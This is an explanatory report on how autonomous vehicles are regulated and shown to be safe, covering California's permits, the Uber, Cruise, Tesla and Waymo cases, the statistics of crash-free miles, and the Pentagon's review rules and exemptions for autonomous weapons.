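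Because the work is divided this way, the CPUC may not consider the main complaint of people who object to a robotaxi service at its hearings. The courts have accepted this arrangement. Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion* reports that a court upheld Waymo's 2023 permit because the application met the CPUC's requirements. Cities have continued to object, and in October 2026 local officials and ride-hail drivers asked the CPUC to give control to local leaders, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*.

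### What California changed in 2025 and 2026

The DMV adopted the mileage minimums and the compulsory safety case on 28 April 2026, after publishing a draft in April 2025 and revising it twice following public comment. The previous deployment rules required a summary of the company's testing, including its total miles, but set no minimum.

The new rules also apply after approval. A company that wants to enlarge its service area, or make certain other changes, must drive another 25,000 test miles and update its safety case. Since July 2026 police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds and direct their cars out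 of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order.

Perhaps the most useful addition is the power to restrict a company without shutting it down. The DMV can now limit the size of a fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather it drives. A regulator that can only suspend a company may hesitate to do so over a moderate problem, particularly once thousands of people rely on the service.

The industry also won concessions while the California DMV was drafting the rules, and the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records them. The DMV replaced reports of "disengagements", when a test driver switches the system off, with reports of system failures. This was sensible, because drivers often take over as a precaution, and a company that encouraged them to do so would have looked worse than a reckless one.

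The DMV made other concessions that weakened the evidence. It had planned to make companies report material changes to a safety case within ten business days, but dropped the idea after they complained of the burden. It also asks companies to describe how their evidence supports the safety case, instead of sending all the evidence. It can request more evidence and bring in outside experts, but its reviewers will start with the company's own account, which may be out of date by the time something goes wrong.

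California's DMV no longer has to accept the manufacturer's own label when deciding whether a car has a feature at Level 3 or above. It may now rely on any relevant information, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and news coverage.

The rules also opened the state to heavy driverless trucks, which need ten times as many test miles at each stage. The first two permits went to Aurora and Kodiak in August, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). In September, CPUC Commissioner Matthew Baker proposed lighter paperwork. He recommended that staff handle routine exemptions, and that a purpose-built robotaxi without windscreen wipers or a rear-view mirror should not need an exemption from the inspection of those parts (CPUC, 2026, *Track 1A Decision*).

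### Approval before sale and recall afterwards

A California permit is unusual in the United States because federal law does not require the government to approve a car before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards or obtains an exemption, according to the California Code of Regulations. Those standards cover things such as brakes and airbags, and include no driving test for software. Once a car is on sale, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate it and order a recall. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has also invited developers of automated driving to publish safety self-assessments. Covington notes that these are voluntary, that NHTSA doesn't approve them, and that companies have tended to submit high-level descriptions of their products.

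In Europe, manufacturers need approval before selling a vehicle. A manufacturer submits a vehicle type to a national authority, which has it tested against published regulations, and approval in one European Union country is valid in the others. The main regulation for Level 3 is United Nations Regulation 157, which took effect in 2021 for motorway driving at up to 60 km/h and which governments later extended to 130 km/h. Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot under it in December 2021. If no regulation fits a new kind of system, a European manufacturer may have no standard under which to seek approval, while an American competitor can start selling and deal with any objections from NHTSA later.

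China's government approves the car and also controls the conditions in which it drives itself and who operates it. Its industry ministry issued the first permits for Level 3 cars in December 2025, and they were narrow. They covered one model from Changan and one from Arcfox, a brand of the carmaker BAIC. The Changan car could drive itself in congested traffic at up to 50 km/h on specified roads in Chongqing, and the Arcfox at up to 80 km/h on specified roads in Beijing. Only designated companies, and not private buyers, could operate the cars at first.

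### Uber leaves for Arizona

On 14 December 2016, Uber began offering rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a DMV testing permit. Uber argued that the cars were not autonomous under state law because an employee sat behind the wheel of each one and had to watch the road. Uber was wrong by SAE International's definitions, under which a test driver's presence doesn't lower a prototype's level of automation.

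The permit would not have been hard to get. wattEV2Buy's *DMV California list of permits for testing autonomous vehicles* reports that Nvidia became the twentieth company to receive one that same week, and that the DMV offered to help Uber apply but the two could not agree on how to classify the technology. A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the cars' registrations. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed the company and the state required no testing permit. California would also have made Uber report how often its drivers had to take over. Uber got a California permit for a couple of cars in 2017, but Arizona became the centre of its road testing.

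In Arizona, Uber could change its test programme without asking anyone. In late 2017 it reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, METRO Magazine reported. Uber had disabled emergency braking to prevent erratic driving, according to Hawkins's account of the preliminary investigation, *Uber self-driving car saw pedestrian but didn't brake before fatal crash*. With that braking disabled, the single operator was the last protection against a collision.

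On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Investigators found that 1.3 seconds before impact, the system detected a need to brake. Fortune (2019) reported from their files that Uber had not programmed the software to recognise and react to jaywalkers. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked up about a second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

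The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot ban anything. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), it found by three votes to none that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber for assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its operators poorly and failing to guard against the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that usually works. It named Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as another contributing factor. In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019), the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, says the crash ended a long chain of decisions by an organisation that "did not make safety the top priority".

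The evidence available to Uber did not support having fewer people in the car. Days after the crash, *The New York Times* reported from internal documents that the company was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between driver interventions in Arizona. Uber was aiming to launch a driverless service there by the end of 2018, and Waymo was already testing cars without drivers near Phoenix. The driving record cannot explain Uber's decision to cut the crew, but none of this proves that the deadline caused it.

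Uber replied that the second employee's job had been to record data, not to keep the car safe. That may be true, but a second person watching the road would have been useful because the car's emergency braking was off. When the NTSB released its files in 2019, Uber said that it valued the "thoroughness" of the investigation. Arizona's governor, who had invited Uber to the state, had suspended its testing eight days after Herzberg's death. He had never set a condition that Uber had to meet.

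### Cruise loses its permits

Cruise followed California's steps in order. In 2022 it became the first company the CPUC allowed to charge for rides without a driver. TaxiPoint's *FULLY AUTONOMOUS FARE PAYING TAXIS ARRIVE* describes a service limited to 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, at no more than 30 mph, between 10 pm and 6 am, and never in heavy rain or fog. Staged autonomy should work this way, with a small service in easy conditions producing evidence for a larger one.

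On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Both companies had approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and a Passenger Safety Plan. The city's fire department had complained for months that stalled robotaxis were obstructing its crews, but the CPUC assessed passenger safety and left driving safety to the DMV. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its active fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed.

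Cruise was under considerable commercial pressure. Waymo won the same approval on the same day. GM had called Cruise a "giant growth opportunity", according to Autoblog's *California DMV yanks GM Cruise's license to operate without a backup driver* (2023), and in June its chief executive, Mary Barra, had repeated a forecast of $50 billion in annual revenue by 2030. Cruise was also running cars in Phoenix and Austin.

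On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and drove off. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard, struck her and stopped. The car's software did not recognise that she was underneath, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A driverless car should normally move out of traffic after a collision, and doing so resembles the minimal risk condition that J3016 describes.

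Cruise met DMV officials the next day. In its suspension order, the California DMV states that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. The department learned that the car had moved again from another government agency and asked for the rest of the footage, which arrived on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect.

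California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* gives two main grounds: the cars were not safe for the public's operation, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise's omission hindered the agency's ability to judge whether the cars were safe. A regulator with few engineers of its own depends heavily on what companies tell it, so withholding facts makes the permit a less reliable gate.

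Cruise disputed the charge, saying it had shown officials the crash video several times (Bloomberg, *California Suspends Cruise's Robotaxi Permit in Blow to GM*, 2023). A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that staff had tried to play the full video in meetings with regulators, that poor internet connections had interfered, and that nobody had mentioned the dragging. This makes the failure look less deliberate but hardly excuses it. In November 2024, in a separate federal case, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

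The suspension was indefinite, and the DMV told Cruise what it would have to do to get the permits back. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. It immediately stopped its driverless cars in San Francisco (KQED, *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*). Within days it had also stopped them everywhere else, saying it wanted to "earn public trust" (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). California's decision had no legal force in Texas or Arizona, so Cruise could have kept operating there.

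Cruise never regained its California driverless permits after the DMV withdrew permission, because GM, its owner, decided not to earn them back. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and an increasingly competitive market. Waymo, approved on the same day as Cruise, continued to expand. The DMV had acted against Cruise eleven days after receiving the full video, and would have had no reason to act then if the other agency had not mentioned the second movement.

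### Tesla and the permits it hasn't sought

Tesla sells its Full Self-Driving software as a Level 2 system that a driver must supervise at all times. In December 2025 the DMV found that Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had misled customers, and it threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars. Tesla changed its marketing and kept the licence. The case concerned advertising, and the software still required no autonomous vehicle permit.

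Tesla does need permits for its planned driverless taxis, and it has done very little to obtain them in California. It has long held the permit to test with a driver. Reuters' *Tesla Not Logging Miles Needed to Secure California Permit* (2026) found that Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in the state in 2025, for the sixth year in a row. Its total since 2016 was 562 miles, according to CBT News, or about 1% of what it needs before it can apply to test without a driver.

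Fine Day Radio's *Tesla fails to take steps for California self-driving cars despite Musk's claims* reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, often presents California's rules as the main obstacle to the company's driverless cars, and that Tesla objected to the mileage minimums and to "overly burdensome reporting requirements" for crashes and malfunctions. It also reports that Waymo received seven regulatory approvals between 2014 and 2023. With its resources, Tesla could meet the 50,000-mile threshold within weeks, though it has some reason to find the number arbitrary, since its customers drive enormous distances with its software switched on. The reporting duties may deter it more, because they would give the DMV a record of the system's failures.

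Tesla applied to the CPUC in November 2024 for a different kind of permit, CBT News reported: a charter-carrier permit, which lets a company carry passengers in cars with human drivers. It now runs a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area on that basis. According to *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese site Sina Finance, Tesla was still absent from the CPUC's lists of autonomous carriers in early December 2026 and had a person at the wheel of every car. It had been serving San José's airport since October 2025, because the limits on driverless cars at airports did not apply to it. Tesla has not applied to run a driverless service, but it filed comments in the CPUC's rulemaking on such services in February (Tesla, 2026).

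Texas had much looser rules. When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin on 22 June 2025, the state required no special permit for a driverless car, only that it be insured, registered, equipped with a recorder and able to obey traffic law. Waymo had been carrying Uber's customers there since March. Musk had told investors in January that Tesla's service would start in June, so any tests Tesla ran after that could have delayed the launch but could not have been the reason for choosing June. A group of Texas legislators asked Tesla to wait until September, when a new state law on driverless vehicles was due to take effect, but Tesla went ahead.

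Tesla started cautiously, with a small fleet, a limited area and an employee monitoring each car from the front passenger seat. In October, Musk said the monitors would be gone from large parts of Austin by the end of the year. In January 2026, about three weeks after that deadline, Tesla began offering some public rides with no employee on board, while other cars kept their monitors. The short delay and gradual start suggest that somebody was checking the cars' performance. But Tesla alone decided what performance was good enough, and it did not have to show any Texas agency the evidence before removing the monitors.

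Tesla did need permission to run robotaxis in Nevada. On 19 August 2026, Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* that the regulator had granted ten of the 5,000 cars requested, with a speed limit of 45 mph and no airport pickups. These limits seemed meant to make a newcomer prove itself, but the next day the state's transportation authority unanimously authorised Tesla to run up to 5,000 fully autonomous cars in the county around Las Vegas during the first year of its permit. *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (Nevada Department of Business and Industry, 2026) gives limits of 1,000 cars each for Waymo and a third company, Aviari.

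The two figures may belong to different stages of Nevada's process, and the larger one is a maximum, subject to an approved operational design domain and other conditions. Even so, Tesla's limit was five times Waymo's, although Waymo had far more experience of operating cars with no one at the wheel. By late 2026 Tesla had permission for thousands of driverless cars in Nevada but could not legally test any in California.

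### Mercedes-Benz steps back from Level 3

Unlike Tesla, Mercedes-Benz accepted the Level 3 label, along with the approvals and responsibility that came with it, and sold Drive Pilot in Germany from 2022. California's DMV gave it a deployment permit in 2023. With the system on, a driver in a motorway traffic jam could read or watch a film, but at first only at up to 60 km/h and in good conditions.

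In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, although no regulator had withdrawn the system's approval. The option was expensive and worked mainly in slow traffic, and the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported weak demand and high production costs. The company focused instead on a Level 2 system that can also handle city streets. That system does more of the driving than Drive Pilot did, but the driver must watch the road throughout.

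## How much evidence of safety a driving record can give

A mediocre driver could easily cover California's minimum of 50,000 test miles without an accident. Waymo puts the national rate for 2022 at 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average American driver has about an 85% chance of driving 50,000 miles without such a crash, and someone who crashes twice as often still has a 72% chance. Deaths are so much rarer that 50,000 miles provide almost no evidence about them.

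### The miles needed to show a low death rate

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how long a record would have to be. Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability r of a death. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. A record with no deaths is convincing only if a car with death rate r would have been unlikely to achieve it by luck. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below r, that chance must be no more than 5%:

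e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the 2013 rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet would need only two months without an injury to show that its injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

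| Human benchmark, per 100 million miles | Miles with no such event, to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The middle column is a minimum because it assumes no failures. After a single death, the requirement rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The last column allows for some failures and gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of 20%. A larger improvement would take far fewer miles to detect.

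The formula also treats every mile as a repeat of the same experiment. If the company changes the software or moves to harder roads, the old miles may no longer apply. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety" before launch. They recommended simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, along with regulations designed to change as evidence arrives.

### What Waymo knew in October 2020

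Waymo (2020) announced on 8 October that it was opening its driverless service in Phoenix to the general public. By the end of September, its cars had covered 74,000 miles with no human driver (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*). The formula requires about 3,700 times as many miles for deaths and 53 times as many for injuries. A car a hundred times as deadly as the average human driver would have had a 92% chance of covering 74,000 miles without killing anyone.

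Waymo also had a much longer record with people behind the wheel. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators, and 65,000 driverless miles. The cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users, ranging from a pedestrian walking into a stationary car to a collision with a driver who ran a red light. Only one happened in driverless operation, when another car hit a Waymo from behind.

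Waymo counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. Whenever an operator took over, Waymo could feed the car's recorded sensor data back into its software and simulate what the car would have done if left alone. If the car's simulated path crossed someone else's, a second model estimated how that person would have reacted. Eight of the 47 contacts were severe enough to set off an airbag, and in all eight another driver had broken a rule or made an error.

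This evidence is useful, but it depends on Waymo's simulation models, which gave each road user one predicted reaction. A real driver might have reacted differently, for example if they were looking at a phone. Schwall and colleagues also conceded that 6.1 million miles were too few to draw meaningful conclusions about the most severe crashes.

### Why supervised miles count for less

A human supervisor prevents some crashes, which makes a car's safety record harder to interpret. Suppose supervisors prevent 99 of every 100 deaths that the software would otherwise cause. Then even 275 million supervised miles without a death would show only that the unsupervised car is less than a hundred times as deadly as a human driver. Nobody knows what share of deaths supervisors actually prevent, so the supervised record alone can't establish an upper limit on the unsupervised death rate.

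Mileage from driver-assistance systems, including Tesla's, has this weakness and others. Customers choose when to switch the system on, and may turn it off where driving is difficult. They also differ from Waymo's operators, whom the company selects for good driving records, trains, and monitors for drowsiness. Such mileage can expose software faults and give engineers rare situations to study, but it cannot show how the car would perform with no one in the driver's seat.

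Counting disengagements doesn't solve the problem, and it penalizes cautious operators. Schwall and colleagues found that fewer than 0.1% of disengagements would have led to contact, and only a tiny fraction were related to safety. An inattentive operator, like Uber's in Tempe, can miss a danger and log nothing. A company can also lower its count by choosing easier streets.

### The argument that took the place of miles

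Waymo had too few miles to settle the question, so it had to rely on a broader argument and start small. A formal version of such an argument is called a safety case. UL 4600, a standard by Underwriters Laboratories and Edge Case Research, describes how to build one for an automated vehicle. The company starts with a goal, such as the car being acceptably safe on a given set of roads, divides it into narrower claims and attaches evidence to each.

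A narrower claim might be that the car always stops for a school bus that is letting children off. To support it, the company would have to show that the car recognises the bus and its extended stop arm in good and poor light, and that it stays stopped until the arm folds away. Some of this evidence could come from simulation and closed-track tests, but the company would also have to explain why those tests represent the streets it plans to serve.

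Webb and colleagues describe a readiness process at Waymo that covered much of this. Waymo fitted its cars with backup braking and steering, analysed hazards, tested the software in chosen scenarios and trained staff to deal with incidents. Before a launch it set performance criteria, giving most weight to severe crashes, and estimated whether the car would meet them. A Safety Board of executives from its safety, engineering and product teams resolved the most serious questions. The company promised to delay any step the car was not ready for.

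Waymo did not publish the numerical criteria, so outsiders could not tell whether the car had passed comfortably or barely. Waymo also decided for itself whether the car had passed, since Arizona required no testing permit.

A safety case can fail because the company overlooks a hazard. For example, it could list pulling over after a collision as a protection without foreseeing that a pedestrian might be trapped under the car, as happened with Cruise. The evidence can also be wrong if simulated drivers brake sooner than real ones, or out of date if the software has changed since the tests. Even when the case is complete and current, someone has to judge how much risk is reasonable, and in 2020 the company that wanted to launch made that judgment.

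Road miles can strengthen a good argument that a car is safe, but they can't replace it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers by a co-author of a follow-up to the RAND report, says that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence was justified beforehand. Suppose engineers believe a car is either a tenth as deadly as a human driver or three times as deadly. A hundred million miles without a death would multiply the odds in favour of the safer possibility by about 24. Engineers who started at even odds would end at 24 to 1, and those who had good reason to start at 9 to 1 would end above 200 to 1. Waymo's 74,000 miles would have moved the odds by about 0.2%.

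Starting small limited the harm to people even if the argument was wrong. From the summer of 2019 Waymo gave driverless rides to a few hundred customers, as Bloomberg News reported in *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). In early 2020 the Phoenix service provided 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which only 5% to 10% were driverless. The cars drove only on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less, and not in heavy rain or dust storms. Even at a hundred times the human death rate, 74,000 miles would have caused 0.08 deaths on average. However, the early customers had signed non-disclosure agreements, so the public learned little from their experience.

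### The statistics arrive

Statistical evidence about injuries came years after the launch. The third column below shows how high the death rate could still be, with 95% confidence, if the cars had been involved in no deaths. The benchmark for human drivers is 1.09.

| Record | Driverless miles | Highest death rate still plausible, per 100 million miles | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To September 2020 | 74,000 | 4,000 | Too few miles to compare |
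| Reported February 2023 | 1 million | 300 | Two police-reportable collisions |
| Paper of 2024 | 7.1 million | 42 | 80% fewer injury crashes |
| Paper of 2025 | 56.7 million | 5.3 | 92% fewer crashes injuring pedestrians |
| To June 2026 | 271.3 million | 1.1 | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |

Waymo itself published the two-collision figure (2023). Kusano and colleagues (2024) made the first large comparison of injuries, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises their results. They compared the crashes that Waymo must report to NHTSA with human crash rates. Besides the 80% reduction in injury crashes, they found 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Their peer-reviewed paper appeared after California had allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco.

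Kusano and colleagues (2025) extended the work to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. According to Waymo, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the human benchmark, and 82% fewer crashes that injured cyclists.

Insurance claims provide a separate check that bears more directly on fault. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles that Waymo did with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for human drivers, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower.

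Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles through June 2026, against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. Its percentages imply 183 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If we treat the benchmark as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 79% to 85%. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the implied count is three against about 58. The interval for that reduction is wider, from 85% to 99%, because the count is so small. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce either result.

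In July 2026 an independent group, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared about 50 million Waymo miles with human driving and also found a large advantage for Waymo. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The advantage may not be the same everywhere, and the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin.

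### Is the comparison fair?

Driving more miles reduces the error from chance, but not the error from a biased benchmark. The most obvious objection to Waymo's benchmark is that the human average includes drunk or distracted drivers and people in old cars. Webb and colleagues had themselves argued that a robotaxi should do better than "the behavior of drivers at their worst". Waymo replies that comparison with the average serves a different purpose, which is to measure how its service changes the risk on today's roads. It says it also tests its software against a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, but nobody records how many miles such people drive, so it cannot calculate their crash rate.

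The insurance study partly answers the complaint. Against drivers of newer cars, Waymo's reductions were still 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury. Professional drivers would be another useful benchmark, but Waymo says public data on them do not cover a wide enough range of outcomes. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) makes a simpler comparison, using the crash rates of ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. It found that test cars with safety drivers crashed about as often as human-driven cars.

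Critics also point out that Waymo's cars stick to urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Waymo takes its human benchmark from the same counties, leaves motorways out of both the human and Waymo figures, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. This answers the criticism well for the streets Waymo serves, but the comparison doesn't cover snow or motorways, and Waymo's data don't allow it to adjust for the time of day.

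The weighting makes San Francisco very influential. The benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix, so the city accounts for more than half of the 1,024 crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers. If San Francisco's benchmark is too high, so is the overall reduction. But Waymo still reports reductions of 71% in Phoenix and 65% in Los Angeles. Waymo also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported to police. Without that correction, the 82% overall reduction would still be about 74%.

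Empty cars are another possible source of bias, because a car with nobody inside has no occupant to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a passenger. Waymo's best reply is that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle have also fallen by 82%.

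Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million in the RAND calculation, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths and uses a national rate for every type of road. Waymo does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes but includes them with serious injuries. It also cites a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging but has the same limits as Waymo's other simulations.

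The hardest objection is that Waymo pools miles from many software releases, so a good average could conceal a bad update. The company says that splitting the record would leave too few miles for each release, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that it evaluates every release before use. The argument about too few miles was stronger when the fleet was small. Waymo added more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, or at least 3.5 million a week. It could now detect a large rise in injury crashes within weeks of an update, although the public would already have been exposed to the risk by then.

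### The school-bus recall

Waymo's cars have also made a dangerous mistake that did not show up in crash statistics. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for the bus and then drove past it. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta reported six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

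NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed one of these incidents. On 10 December Waymo filed a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to Wilson (2026) in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. The remedy was a software update that Waymo said it had finished installing on 17 November. The filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A comparison of crash rates would therefore have counted none of these incidents.

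On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the date on which Waymo said the update was complete.

The update may still have helped. Most of the period that NHTSA examined also came after the fix, and the fleet was driving much further, so later incidents could have outnumbered earlier ones even if they had become less frequent per mile. But if the fix had worked completely, there would have been no later incidents of this kind. Waymo says police have issued it no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has not yet determined whether the remedy was adequate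 or what caused the later incidents.

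## The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons, its exemptions and its waivers

The rules for the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons are public, but officials won't say which weapons have gone through it. Outsiders therefore can't check the review as they could Waymo's school-bus fix. They could see that the fix was incomplete because Waymo's cars drive on public streets and the company had to file its recall with a federal agency.

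### Two approvals for one weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a military service to submit any autonomous weapon outside the exempt classes for review twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees purchasing, joins them for the second. They must verify these main points:

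| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Equipment, tactics and training have demonstrably allowed them to exercise it |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and reliability in those conditions |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Protections are in place, as is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use |
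| Correction | No separate condition | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to fix unintended behaviour |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a legal review |

The directive calls for stronger evidence where a mistake would do more harm. It sets no numerical pass mark, but it makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Such thresholds may now exist, but the conditions for approval don't mention them.

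Even with a numerical limit, testers would struggle to rule out rare errors. They would need about 3,000 engagements without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 engagements, according to the formula that Kalra and Paddock applied to cars. Few programmes could afford to fire that many munitions, so much of the evidence would have to come from simulation. The people who build the simulation have to guess how an enemy will try to fool the weapon.

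The first review also comes fairly late, because formal development begins only after engineers have matured the technology in a major programme, or after a preliminary design review in a smaller one. A service can therefore build and test prototypes before it asks for approval. The definition of fielding is stricter and covers any weapon the military makes available for operational use, however it was purchased, so a service can't avoid review by calling a prototype it sends into combat an experiment.

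A weapon must go through both reviews again after a substantial change, even if only its mission or the expected enemy countermeasures have changed. An ordinary weapon that engineers make autonomous must also go through both, unless the new version is exempt. Smaller software changes require new tests of the critical safety features but no new approval.

This could be difficult to apply to a weapon built around machine learning. The reviewers want proof that engineers can reprogram it quickly, but they must review it again if its algorithms change substantially. The directive doesn't name anyone to decide when a series of small updates amounts to a substantial change. A programme office can consult the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, a panel drawn from the department's policy, purchasing, testing, legal and military staffs, but the directive doesn't require it to.

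### Weapons that skip the review

Four classes of weapon need no senior approval. The first is semi-autonomous weapons, whose operators choose the targets, provided the weapons have no autonomous mode. The second and third are defensive weapons that a person supervises and can stop, and that attack only materiel (objects, not people). The second class protects crewed ships, crewed vehicles and bases with people on them, but only against attacks that are too fast or too large to handle otherwise. The third protects deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. The fourth is autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a device that jams radios.

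An exempt weapon still has to pass ordinary testing, legal review and purchasing approval. The exemption removes only the extra decision by senior officials.

The directive does not apply at all to some other systems, including mines, unarmed drones and cyber weapons. A program that picks and attacks computer networks on its own would therefore need no approval under the directive.

### One munition, changed a feature at a time

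Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition, a small drone that carries a warhead and circles an area until it finds a target. This one searches a valley for vehicles that match a stored list and dives on the first match. It is a lethal, offensive weapon that selects its own target, so it needs both approvals.

The Army adds a video link and an abort button so that an operator can watch the munition and stop it. The munition still needs the review, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only those used for defence.

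The Army then changes the munition's mission to circling over a base with soldiers on it and ramming enemy drones during a massed raid. The munition is now exempt from the review because it is a supervised weapon that defends an installation against materiel targets.

The munition can easily become subject to review again, since any one of three changes would be enough. If the Army adds the people launching the enemy drones to the target list, the munition no longer attacks only materiel. If engineers remove the abort link to save money, nobody supervises the munition. If a foot patrol takes it along for protection, it is no longer defending a base or a vehicle.

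The Army could also keep the original mission but have the operator select each vehicle on a screen before the munition dives. The munition would then be semi-autonomous and would no longer need the review, even though its warhead and the valley where it is used would be the same. The Army would have to give up any intention of letting the munition select targets without an operator.

Finally, the Army could replace the warhead with a jammer that disables the vehicles' radios. The munition would then be exempt from the review even if nobody supervised it. If the Army used a camera instead of a jammer, the directive wouldn't apply at all.

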